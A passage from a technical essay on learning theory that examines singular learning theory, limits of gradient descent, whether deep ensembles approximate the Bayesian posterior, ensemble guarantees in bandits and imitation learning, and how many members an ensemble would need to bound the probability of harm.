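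These results give the actual error, whereas the generalisation bounds gave only upper limits, which were often loose. But the results apply to very large networks with random inputs and a teacher that matches the prior. If the teacher does not match the prior, the Nishimori identity fails, so the approach relies heavily on a form of realizability. Some of the calculations also use physicists' methods that mathematicians haven't fully justified.

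### Singular learning theory

When a class has d continuous parameters, the regret of a Bayesian learner typically grows as (d/2) ln n. This assumes that changing any parameter changes the predictions. In a neural network, many changes to the weights have no effect. For example, we can double a and halve b in the abx network without changing its output. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers models of this sort. His formula for the probability of the data under the mixture is

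−ln P(D) ≈ loss of the best setting + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n,

leaving out terms that stay bounded as n grows. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, takes the place of d/2 and is never larger than d/2. The number m is a whole number, usually 1, that adds a small correction. The expected extra log loss on the next observation is about λ/n.

We can calculate λ from how much prior weight lies on networks that predict almost as well as the best one. Let a and b each be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the true product be zero. An ordinary model with two parameters predicts well only if both are close to their true values, and the chance that both are within 0.01 is 0.01%. In the abx network, only the product ab has to be within 0.01 of zero, and the chance of that is 5.6%. The good settings form a cross along the lines a = 0 and b = 0.

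With 10,000 examples, and ignoring random fluctuations in the data, the mixture's regret is 8.8 nats for the ordinary model and 2.7 for the abx network. With 100 times as much data, the regret for the ordinary model rises by 4.6 nats, which is ln 100, so λ = 1. The regret for the abx network rises by only 1.9 nats. This is ½ ln 100 minus a correction of 0.4, which arises because the two lines cross, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

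The learning coefficient λ also depends on the true function. For example, a network might compute a weighted sum of 100 inputs, with weights b₁ to b₁₀₀, and then multiply it by a, giving 101 parameters in total. If the inputs affect the output, λ is 50. If they don't, λ is ½, because the network predicts correctly whenever a is zero, whatever the other weights are. With 10,000 examples, the λ ln n term is 460 nats in the first case and 4.6 in the second. The posterior favours simple functions here even though the prior includes no explicit preference for simplicity.

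This preference can make the posterior change abruptly. Suppose one region of the weight space has λ = 50 and fits the data best, while another has λ = 10 and a loss 0.01 nats higher per observation. Ignoring constant terms, the posterior puts most of its mass on the simpler region until 0.01n exceeds 40 ln n, at about 43,000 examples, and then shifts to the region that fits better.

Watanabe's theory assumes i.i.d. data, smooth enough functions, and a dataset that grows while the network stays the same size. The exact value of λ is unknown for most large networks, so researchers estimate a local version of it by sampling near the trained weights. The estimate gives some idea of how many ways the weights can change without making the predictions worse, but it doesn't guarantee how the network will behave.

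### Does the theory apply to gradient descent?

Some researchers use singular learning theory to study how networks develop during training. They expect training to pass through stages, much as the posterior moves between regions of parameter space as the amount of data grows. Deep linear networks trained by gradient descent do learn in similar stages, picking up one pattern at a time. But these stages occur as training continues on the same data, and no general theorem connects them to the changes in the posterior.

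In the abx network, the posterior and the result of training can differ widely. Suppose the best-fitting product ab is exactly zero, and both the prior and the starting weights are uniform on the square from −1 to 1. With 10,000 examples, about 14% of the posterior lies where a and b are both within 0.1 of zero. With 100 million examples, 53% does. The posterior concentrates there because, when one weight is small, a wider range of values for the other fits the data. Gradient descent with very small steps ends in the same region from only 3.5% of starting points, however much data there is, because it leaves a² − b² unchanged.

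Ordinary training is noisier than this, and the noise may bring its results closer to the posterior. Simon and colleagues describe evidence that larger steps and smaller batches of examples push networks towards regions where the error is less curved. In the abx network, the curvature along the cross is lowest at the centre, so this noise would push the weights towards the centre, which the posterior also favours. The noise also means that a² − b² is no longer conserved.

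A modified version of gradient descent samples from the posterior if it takes small steps, has the right kind of noise and runs for long enough. In practice, the noise in stochastic gradient descent is stronger in some directions than in others, and training stops long before it could explore a large network's weight space. A theory of the posterior might still predict some features of training, but each prediction needs its own experimental check. A surprising prediction about how fine-tuning changes a language model would be good evidence for the theory if experiments confirmed it.

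Simon and colleagues regard singular learning theory as an attempt to reach the same goal as their own approach, but with different tools. They think researchers using each approach could learn from the other.

### When the end of the path has a formula

Several of the clearest theorems about gradient descent show that it reaches a solution we can define without referring to its path. In linear regression with more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Every step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights never move in a direction that has no effect on the fit.

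In 2020, Peter Bartlett and colleagues showed when a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well, a phenomenon they called benign overfitting. Suppose each input has one useful coordinate with variance 1 and a million irrelevant ones, each with variance one in a million. Training can fit noise of size 1 in each of 100 examples by using the irrelevant coordinates. The memorised noise changes the prediction on a new input by only about 0.01, because the input's irrelevant coordinates are almost unrelated to those in the training data. The useful coordinate's effect on the prediction shrinks by about 1%. If there were fewer irrelevant coordinates with the same total variance, the memorised noise would change predictions more.

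Theorists have studied how networks that change their features learn targets with a simple hidden structure. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) considered functions of d inputs that depend on only a few directions in the input space. If the function is a polynomial of degree 4 and there are 100 inputs, a method with a fixed kernel needs about d⁴, or 100 million, examples. Under some conditions, a network with one hidden layer, trained by a specially designed form of gradient descent, needs about d², or 10,000, leaving out constants. The theorem assumes that the inputs are drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, but unlike Kohler's theorem, it shows a benefit from learning features.

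### Problems that gradient descent can't solve

Gradient descent can't have a guarantee as general as the Bayesian regret bound. Suppose each input is 100 random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some secret subset are ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets. A Bayesian learner that starts with equal weight on each subset and predicts by majority vote makes at most 100 mistakes, just as it made at most 10 with 1,024 hypotheses.

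Gradient descent makes almost no progress. Labels based on different subsets are uncorrelated, so for a typical subset, the part of the average gradient that depends on the subset is about 2⁻⁵⁰ of the gradient's possible size, or one part in 10¹⁵. The random variation in an average over a million examples is far larger, at about one part in 1,000. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved this type of result in 2017, and it holds for every network architecture.

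The proof assumes that training averages over many examples or has limited precision. Abbe and Sandon later showed that stochastic gradient descent can in principle imitate any efficient learning algorithm if the network is built for the purpose and each step uses a single example with enough precision, but this result doesn't help much with ordinary networks.

An algebraic method, unlike gradient descent, can find the secret subset efficiently, but it stops working if 10% of the labels are wrong. The Bayesian regret bound is then still only ln 2¹⁰⁰, or 69 nats, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute the predictions that satisfy it, and the security of some encryption schemes depends on the problem being hard. The regret bound is easier to prove partly because it doesn't account for the computation needed to find the posterior.

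Recent surveys differ somewhat on how close the theory of training is to maturity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a collection of theories, each with its own assumptions, that no single theorem unifies. Simon and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that a general theory is emerging, comparable to mechanics in physics. They cite work that closely models whole training runs of realistic networks when each step uses all the data. They also cite rules for choosing a large network's step size from experiments on small ones.

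Proponents of this theory hope that it will one day provide rigorous foundations for AI safety work. But it is designed mainly to predict average behaviour accurately, not to bound the worst case.

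## Does an ensemble of networks sample from the Bayesian posterior?

The simplest way an ensemble could inherit the Bayesian guarantees is if each member were a random draw from the posterior. The average of enough such draws comes as close as we like to the Bayes mixture. The sceptic in the 2024 exchange thought that ordinary training already nearly does this. He simplified the posterior to randomly initialized networks that happen to do well enough on the training data. He claimed that training N networks from different random initializations approximates drawing N networks from this posterior very well. He regarded this as a prediction of singular learning theory and of most other theories of how networks learn.

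For the abx network, the claim failed when gradient descent took very small steps. But that network has only two weights, and some experimental evidence supports the claim for larger networks.

### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the claim directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* Their co-authors include Skalse, who accepted much of the sceptic's argument. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell even numbers from odd ones, and stopped as soon as it classified all of them correctly. They did this a million times and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. To estimate the posterior, they drew another million labellings from the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks.

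There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images as even or odd. Under both methods, the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability. The probabilities that the two methods gave a labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found broadly similar agreement for pictures of clothes, film reviews and a small non-image dataset, and for several variants of gradient descent.

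Their explanation is heuristic. Some functions occupy a region of weight space many orders of magnitude larger than others do. A random draw is far more likely to land in such a region, and training is probably more likely to end there too, unless other influences on training outweigh the difference in size.

If this is right, the match should get worse when the regions differ less in size. Mingard and colleagues tested this by randomising 20% of the training labels. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior. Labellings that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. So training found nearly all the labellings that are probable under the posterior, but also many that are not. This matters because real datasets often contain wrong or unpredictable labels.

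Some settings that do not affect the posterior also changed the results. With one popular variant of gradient descent, raising the number of examples per step from 32 to 512 increased the average error on the digits from 1.13% to 2.67%.

The experiments provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. They count two networks as the same function if the networks agree on every image in a test set of at most 100, drawn from the same source as the training data. Using many more images isn't feasible, since doubling the number means roughly squaring the number of training runs. Matching the posterior's probabilities to within a factor of ten may also not be close enough to bound a small probability of harm.

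In *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Wilson and Izmailov defend a weaker claim, which doesn't require the members to be posterior samples. The Bayes mixture is an integral, and people can usually train only 10 to 100 networks to estimate it. With so few networks, random draws would be wasteful, because several might represent almost the same function. It is better to pick networks that fit the data well and differ from each other, which is roughly what training from separate starting points does.

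Wilson and Izmailov illustrate this with a small regression problem, in which they compare an ensemble of 50 networks with 5,000 samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The ensemble's predictions were closer to the Monte Carlo predictions than those of variational inference were. Variational inference fits a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, to the posterior, and a single bell curve covers only one of the posterior's many peaks. Wilson and Izmailov concede that no theory guarantees the quality of the ensemble's approximation, but they point out that almost no practical method for large networks has such a guarantee.

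### What a very wide ensemble computes

For very wide networks, we can work out the distribution of the members exactly. A network trained to convergence on squared error, without any penalty on its weights, ends at

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is its random starting function, X and y are the training inputs and outputs, and Θ is the neural tangent kernel. Training keeps the starting function and adds a correction that makes it pass through the data.

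*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains why such ensemble members are not usually posterior samples. Each member's starting function is drawn from a Gaussian process with kernel K, but training corrects it using a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel Θ. Lee and colleagues had observed in 2019 that the trained functions follow a Gaussian process posterior only if one kernel is a multiple of the other.

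Suppose there is one training input, x₁, and one new input, x. Under K, the function has variance 1 at each input and covariance 0.8 between them. The corresponding values under Θ are 2 and 1.2. A trained member predicts f₀(x) + 0.6 (y − f₀(x₁)), because 1.2/2 = 0.6.

| Predictions at x | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.6y | 0.40 |
| Posterior with prior kernel K | 0.8y | 0.36 |
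| Posterior with prior kernel Θ | 0.6y | 1.28 |

The ensemble has the mean of one posterior and a variance close to that of the other. Multiplying Θ by 0.31 would reduce its posterior variance to 0.40 at this input, but the same factor would be wrong elsewhere. At an input unrelated to x₁, the ensemble's variance is 1 and the variance under Θ is 2, so the right factor is 0.5.

One remedy is to train only the last layer. Both kernels are then K, up to a constant factor, and each member is an exact draw from the posterior whose prior is the distribution of starting networks, which is the prior the sceptic had in mind. But the hidden layers stay at their random values, so the network can't learn features.

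He et al. instead train all the layers and add a fixed random function δ to each member's output. They construct δ by drawing a second set of random weights, setting those of the last layer to zero, and multiplying the rest by the gradient of the network's output at its starting weights. In the example, δ adds 1 to each variance and 0.4 to the covariance, so the member starts with variance 2 and covariance 1.2, the values given by Θ. After training, the member is an exact draw from the posterior with prior kernel Θ, and its variance at x is 1.28.

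The modification changes the ensemble's uncertainty but not its average prediction. He and colleagues prove that, with very wide networks and infinitely many members, the modified ensemble's predictions are at least as uncertain as the ordinary ensemble's. But the modified ensemble gives a posterior for the prior Θ, while the distribution of starting networks is K. So even this theorem doesn't show that training from random weights samples from the posterior that the sceptic described.

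### Anchored ensembles

The example assumed data without noise. For noisy data, we can turn training into sampling in another way, illustrated here with a model that has one weight w. Let the prior for w have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the single observation y be w plus noise of variance 1. The exact posterior has mean y/2 and variance ½.

Ordinary training with a penalty on the weight minimises (y − w)² + w². Every member ends at y/2, wherever it started, so the ensemble has no spread at all. Now give each member its own noisy copy of the observation, y′ = y + ε, and its own anchor a, drawn from the prior. If it minimises

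(y′ − w)² + (w − a)²,

it ends at (y′ + a)/2. This has mean y/2 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = ½, so each member is an exact posterior sample.

Osband and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2018 for use in reinforcement learning. Pearce and colleagues use the same idea in their anchored ensembles, where a penalty pulls each network's weights towards its own random anchor instead of towards zero. The sampling is exact if the model is linear in its weights, the prior and the noise are Gaussian, and training reaches the minimum. Very wide networks are nearly linear around their starting weights, but anchoring alone doesn't fix the mismatch between K and Θ. For noisy data, He and colleagues therefore combine their added function δ with noisy targets and a penalty that pulls the weights towards their starting values.

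They tested the combination on networks of ordinary size. They trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits, then tested them on both digits and letters, for which every answer is wrong. Among predictions with at least 60% confidence, the modified ensembles' error was over 15% lower than that of ordinary ones, though the modified ensembles made about 0.2% more errors on the digits. When they trained ensembles on one set of colour photographs and tested them on both that set and another, they found no clear difference.

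The theory covers only networks whose hidden layers hardly change during training, and it treats classification as regression on numerical labels. He et al. note that real models are always misspecified, so it is impossible to say in general when extra caution will help.

### Why adding members isn't enough

As an ordinary ensemble grows, its prediction converges to the average over all possible training runs. This average equals the Bayes mixture only if training produces each function with its posterior probability. Suppose the posterior has 90% of its weight in a broad valley of the error surface and 10% in a narrow one, but half of all random starts lead to each valley. As the ensemble grows, its proportions will then approach 50:50 instead of the correct 90:10.

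Training also tends to move each member to a local minimum of the loss, while the posterior spreads out around that minimum. In the one-weight example, the variance across a million ordinary members would still be zero, while the posterior variance is ½.

The noise in stochastic gradient descent might supply some of the missing spread. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses training with a constant step size, which keeps the weights moving around a minimum instead of settling there. With suitable settings, the weights visited approximate samples from a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives conditions under which a long enough run would produce exact samples. The noise would have to be equally strong in all directions and throughout the weight space, and its strength, expressed as a temperature,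 would have to be 1.

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) proposed training the members together and pushing them apart. Each member moves in the direction

∇ log(posterior) − ∇ log(density of members),

so it climbs towards higher posterior weight but away from places where other members are crowded. With very many members, these forces cancel everywhere only when the members are distributed like the posterior. In the one-weight example, the repulsion would stop them from all collapsing to y/2. Wild and colleagues (2023) studied an idealised form of training and likewise concluded that ensembles are not Bayesian unless the members train jointly with an explicit term for diversity. Estimating the density of a few members in a space with millions of dimensions is very difficult, though.

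In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) use ensembles of 100 networks to predict El Niño. They note that methods with these convergence guarantees haven't beaten ordinary ensembles in practice, and suggest that a network's loss may have so many valleys that random starts already provide enough variety.

### Comparison with long Monte Carlo runs

The most direct test for a realistic network is to sample from the posterior itself. Izmailov and colleagues attempted this in another 2021 study, *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used hundreds of specialised processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for a 20-layer network that classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-10. The method produces chains of networks, each a modification of the one before. Ordinary training typically takes a few hundred passes through the training data, but Jordahn,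 Jensen and colleagues (2025) report in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* that some chains in this experiment, which they call the largest of its kind, needed more than 60 million.

Izmailov and colleagues then measured how well the predictions of methods that need less computation agreed with the Monte Carlo predictions on distorted photographs. For comparison, they measured the agreement between one Monte Carlo chain and the average of two others. Ensembles agreed with the Monte Carlo runs much better than variational inference did, and about as well as Monte Carlo methods that use only part of the data at each step, which are faster but less exact.

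It's unclear how well the chains represent the whole posterior. Jordahn and colleagues mention later work that questions whether the chains explored it fully. If all of them missed the same regions, comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal it.

Ensembles can still behave differently from the posterior on some unfamiliar inputs, despite their relatively good agreement with it in this study. In the earlier experiments with foggy digits, the ensemble beat the Bayesian networks because the training penalty had shrunk the weights on pixels that were always black. Without a penalty, gradient descent would have left those weights at their random starting values, because a black pixel contributes nothing to the gradient. The ensemble's members would then have resembled posterior samples in this respect and would probably have made similar mistakes. A routine training setting can therefore affect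 how closely an ensemble matches the posterior, and a closer match doesn't always make the ensemble more accurate.

### Cold posteriors

Even on ordinary test data, the exact posterior may not predict best. Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian neural networks often did better with a sharpened, or "cold", posterior:

new weight of w ∝ [P(D | w) P(w)]^(1/T).

T is the temperature, and T = 1 gives Bayes' rule. Lower temperatures give more weight to the best-supported networks, and as T approaches zero, only the MAP estimate remains. In the original coin example, T = ½ raises the weight of the biased coin after two heads from 0.76 to 0.91. In Wenzel's experiments on images and text, sampling at T = 1 gave worse predictions than training a single network by stochastic gradient descent, and lowering the temperature improved them significantly.

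If the prior and likelihood were right, this couldn't happen on average, because the Bayes mixture would have the lowest expected log loss of any predictor. So either the sampling was inaccurate or some assumption was wrong. Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the simple bell-shaped priors most researchers use were wrong.

The long Monte Carlo runs showed little benefit from cooling, and Izmailov and colleagues attributed most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of each image. These copies make it unclear how many independent observations the data contain. Another proposed explanation is that the labels in standard datasets are unusually reliable. If a dataset's curators discard images on which annotators disagree, each remaining label is stronger evidence than the likelihood assumes.

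SafeBayes adjusts for misspecification in the opposite direction, by giving the data less weight than Bayes' rule does. We therefore cannot decide whether to give the data more or less weight just from knowing that a model is misspecified.

Jordahn and colleagues found a related puzzle when they tried to make ensembles more Bayesian. They trained 30 networks for each combination of task and network design. The tasks involved photographs, film reviews and molecules. They then added similar networks around each trained one, to imitate the posterior within its valley. This usually improved the predictions of a single network. But once an ensemble had 10 or 20 trained networks, plain ensembles generally had the lower log loss on ordinary test data. The ensembles with added networks were still slightly better at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

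For the photographs, Jordahn and colleagues also tried narrowing the distribution of weights around each network, which is like cooling the posterior within each valley of the loss, and log loss improved in nearly every case. This could mean that the exact posterior isn't the best target, but the distributions may also have been poor approximations of it. For example, two of the three methods varied only the last layer of each network.

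### A prior learned from the data

An ordinary ensemble is exactly Bayesian if the learner may choose its prior after seeing the data. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, prove this with a short argument. Empirical Bayes is a family of methods that fit the prior to the data. In the version they use, the learner picks the prior π that gives the data the highest probability,

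P(D) = average of P(D | w) over π.

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the best prior puts all its weight on the settings of w that fit the data best. These settings all give the data the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. One such prior gives weight 1/M to each of M best-fitting networks, and its Bayes mixture is the ensemble's average prediction.

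The proof assumes that a best fit exists, that any distribution can serve as a prior, and that training brings every member to a best fit. It doesn't contradict Wild and colleagues, who keep the prior fixed.

The same argument applies to a single best-fitting network, or to five identical copies of it, so it can't explain why an ensemble with varied members predicts better than one network. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that many priors are equally good by this standard, and that all of them may be too strong because they make Bayesian inference trivial. They suggest that favouring more diverse priors might improve the ensemble's uncertainty estimates.

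A prior fitted in this way loses the guarantees of a fixed prior. Suppose a learner considers coins with every possible bias and sees two heads. The best-fitting coin always lands heads, so the learned prior gives it all the weight. If the next toss is tails, the learner's log loss is infinite. The lower bound on the posterior probability of the true hypothesis also becomes useless, because that hypothesis has zero prior weight unless training happened to find it.

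PAC-Bayes bounds also fail when the prior equals the posterior, because that prior depends on the data. The KL term is then zero. For a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten categories, the formula would put the true error below 0.03% with 95% confidence, although the true error is 90%.

Engineers can avoid the problem by splitting the data. If they fit the prior to one half, it is fixed before they use the other half, so they can use that second half to update the weights and compute a valid PAC-Bayes bound. The regret bound also holds on the second half, but only relative to hypotheses in the learned prior. If that prior consists of five networks, the learner can shift weight among them but cannot give any to a sixth, even if the sixth would have been better.

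## What can be proved about an ensemble in its own right?

An ensemble also has guarantees that don't depend on whether its members resemble posterior samples. The simplest is that the log loss of the averaged prediction is never greater than the average of the members' log losses. This follows from Jensen's inequality because the negative logarithm is convex, and it holds for any set of networks and any input, even one very unlike the training data.

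For example, suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct label. Their log losses are 0.11 and 2.30, an average of 1.20. The ensemble averages the two probabilities to 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69. This is better than a network picked at random from the pair would do on average, but much worse than the better of the two.

Another common measure is the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) shows that, on this score, an ensemble improves on its members' average by exactly the variance of their predictions, added up over the labels. The two networks score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82, and the ensemble scores 0.50. The difference of 0.32 is the variance. We can therefore calculate the improvement on any input without knowing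 the correct label, and it is zero if all the members agree. But the variance doesn't measure how good the averaged prediction is.

Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to the number of mistakes. If there are two labels and three networks give the correct one probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, then two of the networks are right, but the average probability is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong.

### Equal weights or Bayesian weights

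After training, we can treat N networks as N fixed hypotheses and update their weights by Bayes' rule as new labelled data arrive. The regret bound for a Bayes mixture then applies, with a prior weight of 1/N for each network. Over any number of predictions, on any data, the ensemble's total log loss exceeds that of its best member by at most ln N, which is 2.3 nats for ten networks. If the weights instead stay equal, the excess can be up to ln N on every prediction.

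If one of ten networks always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other nine always give it 0.1, their equally weighted average gives it 0.18. The average's log loss is 1.6 nats higher per prediction than the good network's, or about 1,600 nats over a thousand predictions. If Bayes' rule updates the weights, the good network's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5 after one label, 0.9 after two and 0.99 after three, and the total extra loss stays below 2.3 nats.

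Reweighting requires someone to supply correct labels during use, and it can also make the predictions worse. Suppose network A assigns probability 0.9 to the correct label on some images and 0.1 on the rest, while network B does the reverse. Their equal-weight average always assigns it 0.5, which loses 69 nats over 100 images. If A assigns 0.9 on 55 of the 100, Bayes' rule ends with odds of 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of A, and the reweighted ensemble loses 110 nats. The regret bound still holds, because A alone loses 109.

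A simple remedy is to add the equal-weight average to the list as one more hypothesis. The total loss is then at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats, above the average's loss of 69 nats. For ten networks, adding the average raises the regret bound only from 2.3 to 2.4 nats, and the bound then holds against the plain ensemble as well as every member.

### Weights from a PAC-Bayes bound

Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, object to Bayesian weighting for much the same reason. As data accumulate, the posterior tends to concentrate on the single best network, so the other networks have too little weight to cancel out its errors. They instead choose the weights by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound that Masegosa and colleagues proved in 2020. The bound uses the tandem loss, which is the probability that two networks both err on the same example.

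If a weighted vote is wrong on an example, networks with at least half of the weight are wrong on it. Two networks drawn at random according to the weights are then both wrong with a probability of at least ¼. The vote's error rate is therefore at most four times the average tandem loss, which is the probability that two networks drawn this way are both wrong on the same example. In a large ensemble whose members each err on 10% of examples, independently of one another, the average tandem loss is about 1% and the bound is about 4%. If the members all err on the same 10%, the bound is 40%. An older bound, twice the average error rate, gives 20% in both cases because it doesn't depend on how the errors overlap.

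The full bound allows for the limited amount of data. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all weightings ρ at once,

error of the vote ≤ 4 [ T / (1 − λ/2) + (2 KL(ρ ‖ π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (λ(1 − λ/2)n) ].

Here T is the average tandem loss on n examples that the networks did not train on, π is a set of weights fixed in advance, and λ is any number between 0 and 2. Hauptvogel and Igel adjusted ρ and λ to minimize the right side. The table gives the accuracy that the bound guarantees with 95% confidence, and the measured accuracy of the vote with the adjusted weights.

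| Task and network | Guaranteed, equal weights | Guaranteed, adjusted weights | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 categories (ResNet20) | 42.5% | 74.3% | 93.8% |
| Photographs, 10 categories (WRN28-10) | 79.4% | 83.3% | 96.6% |
| Photographs, 100 categories (ResNet110) | 0% | 12.7% | 79.1% |
| Eye scans, 5 grades of disease (ResNet50) | 68.6% | 69.5% | 91.2% |

These ensembles included copies of each network saved partway through training. These copies are often less accurate, and the adjusted weights mostly favoured the better ones. When the ensembles contained only finished networks, adjusting the weights changed their measured accuracy by at most about 0.1 points. The method therefore improved the guarantee much more than the predictions.

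Held-out data can give a stronger guarantee more directly. If a finished ensemble scores 93.8% on 5,000 new images, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true accuracy above 92% with 95% confidence. Unlike this guarantee, the PAC-Bayes bound holds even when engineers use the same images to choose the weights. But they could instead choose the weights with half the images and test the ensemble on the other half.

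### Ensembles that choose actions

In a linear bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. Each action is a list of d numbers, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights the learner doesn't know. Regret is the reward lost by not always taking the best action. Thompson sampling, a standard Bayesian method, draws one hypothesis from the posterior at each step and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This makes the learner try uncertain actions often enough to learn about them.

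*Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) proposed a substitute for sampling from the posterior in problems where that is hard. The learner trains m models, each on its own noisy copy of the rewards, and pulls each towards its own random starting point, much as in an anchored ensemble. At each step it picks a model at random and takes the action with the highest reward predicted by that model.

The researchers who published the original regret proof for ensemble sampling later confirmed that it contained an error. The analysis is difficult because the models choose the actions that generate their own training data. A valid bound from 2022 required the number of models to grow in proportion to the number of steps T, which defeated the purpose of using a small ensemble. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári, 2023) reduced the requirement to a multiple of d ln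 T, where d is the dimension of the problem. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) kept that number of models and lowered the regret bound to about d^(3/2) √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the known guarantee for Thompson sampling.

In these proofs, a constant fraction of the models must overestimate the best available reward at every step, so that the learner keeps testing actions that might be better than they seem. To ensure this, the algorithm makes the models vary much more than exact posterior samples would.

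In the 2023 paper's subtitle, which states that small ensembles suffice, "small" refers to how the required number of models grows. The 2026 theorem requires at least 2,000 d ln(T/δ) models, where d is the number of features and T is the number of steps. With ten features, a million steps and δ = 0.01, that is about 368,000 models for a guarantee that holds with 96% confidence.

However, the number of models can't fall below about d/2. If the learner may choose any action of length at most 1, every action it takes is a combination of the models' random starting directions. With d/2 models, those directions span at most half of the d dimensions, so the learner never tests the rest. If the unknown weights point in a random direction, the learner loses at least 29% of the achievable reward on average, however long it runs.

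*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) narrowed the gap. Its algorithm keeps all the data but redraws the models' random noise whenever the amount of evidence in some direction has more than doubled, so the proof has to control the models only between one redraw and the next. The required number of models grows as d(ln d + ln ln T) instead of d ln T. In the example, this replaces a factor of 13.8 with 4.9, though the theorem does not specify the constant in front. In the paper's experiments, much smaller ensembles had regret similar to that of existing methods.

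All these theorems assume that the expected reward is linear in the known features (a form of realizability), that the noise rarely takes extreme values, and that the features and unknown weights are bounded. Janz and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles have no clear advantage over Thompson sampling in linear problems, where the exact posterior is easy to compute. They treat these problems as a test of methods that people use with neural networks, where such proofs don't yet exist. A regret bound doesn't guarantee safety, since the learner finds out which actions are bad by trying them.

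Li and Zhang (2024) use an ensemble to imitate an expert in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, without assuming that any policy in the learner's class matches the expert. In each round, the learner trains several policies on all the demonstrations so far. Each policy is also trained on its own batch of invented examples with random labels, which keeps the ensemble from changing too much in response to the latest data. The learner then acts according to the ensemble, and the expert labels some of the situations the learner reaches.

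Over N rounds, the learner's average rate of disagreement with the expert approaches that of the best single policy in the class, judged in the same situations. The gap shrinks roughly as 1/√N. In an episode of H steps, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most μH times its rate of disagreement, where μ is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With H = 100, μ = 2 and 1% disagreement, the excess is at most 2. If a mistake can't be undone and every later step adds a loss of 1, μ is about 100 and the bound rises to 100, which is the loss from failing at every step.

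The proof requires a training routine that always finds the policy with the fewest errors on a given dataset, and samples from a distribution that covers every situation any of the policies might reach. Both are hard to guarantee for neural networks in an open environment. A practical version dropped the second requirement and trained each policy on a random resample of the demonstrations. With five policies, it beat the standard methods on four simulated robot-control tasks, except in one setting, where it tied with the best of them. Li and Zhang also trained a single policy on the ensemble's data, and it did about as well as the ensemble. So the benefit came from the situations the ensemble selected for labeling, not from averaging its predictions.

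### How many members would the harm bound need?

The Bayesian harm bound uses the most pessimistic hypothesis that still has enough posterior weight. To see whether an ensemble could replace it, let us assume that the members are independent draws from the exact posterior, even though training doesn't generally produce such draws. None of the N members predicts that a certain action will do harm. If the hypotheses that do predict harm have a combined posterior weight of q, the chance of missing them all is (1 − q)^N. With 95% confidence, then,

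q < 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N.

Ten members show only that q is below 26%, and a thousand show that it is below 0.3%. In the earlier example with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, the leading set had to include hypotheses with weights as low as about 0.00001. An ensemble needs about 300,000 members to have a 95% chance of including a particular hypothesis of that weight.

The sceptic in the 2024 exchange similarly argued that an ensemble of N members could not bound harm probabilities below 1/N, and he derived the bounds from Hoeffding's inequality. The 1/N rate is right, but it comes from the binomial calculation above. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that shrinks only as 1/√N, because it doesn't use the small variance of rare events. For a thousand members it gives 3.9% instead of 0.3%, and reaching 0.001% would take 15 billion members.

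The calculation also covers only one action, chosen without looking at the ensemble. If an agent searches a million actions for one that no member objects to, a thousand members guarantee only that q is below 1.7% for the action the agent finds. The Bayesian bound, by contrast, covers all actions at once.

The sceptic thought that other problems would arise before the 1/N limit mattered. One was hypotheses that raise false alarms, such as the one that predicts harm whenever a human would be confused. These would make a Bayesian learner always report some probability of harm in the cases where we most need its advice. If such hypotheses have more weight than 1/N, being able to detect rarer ones is of little use.

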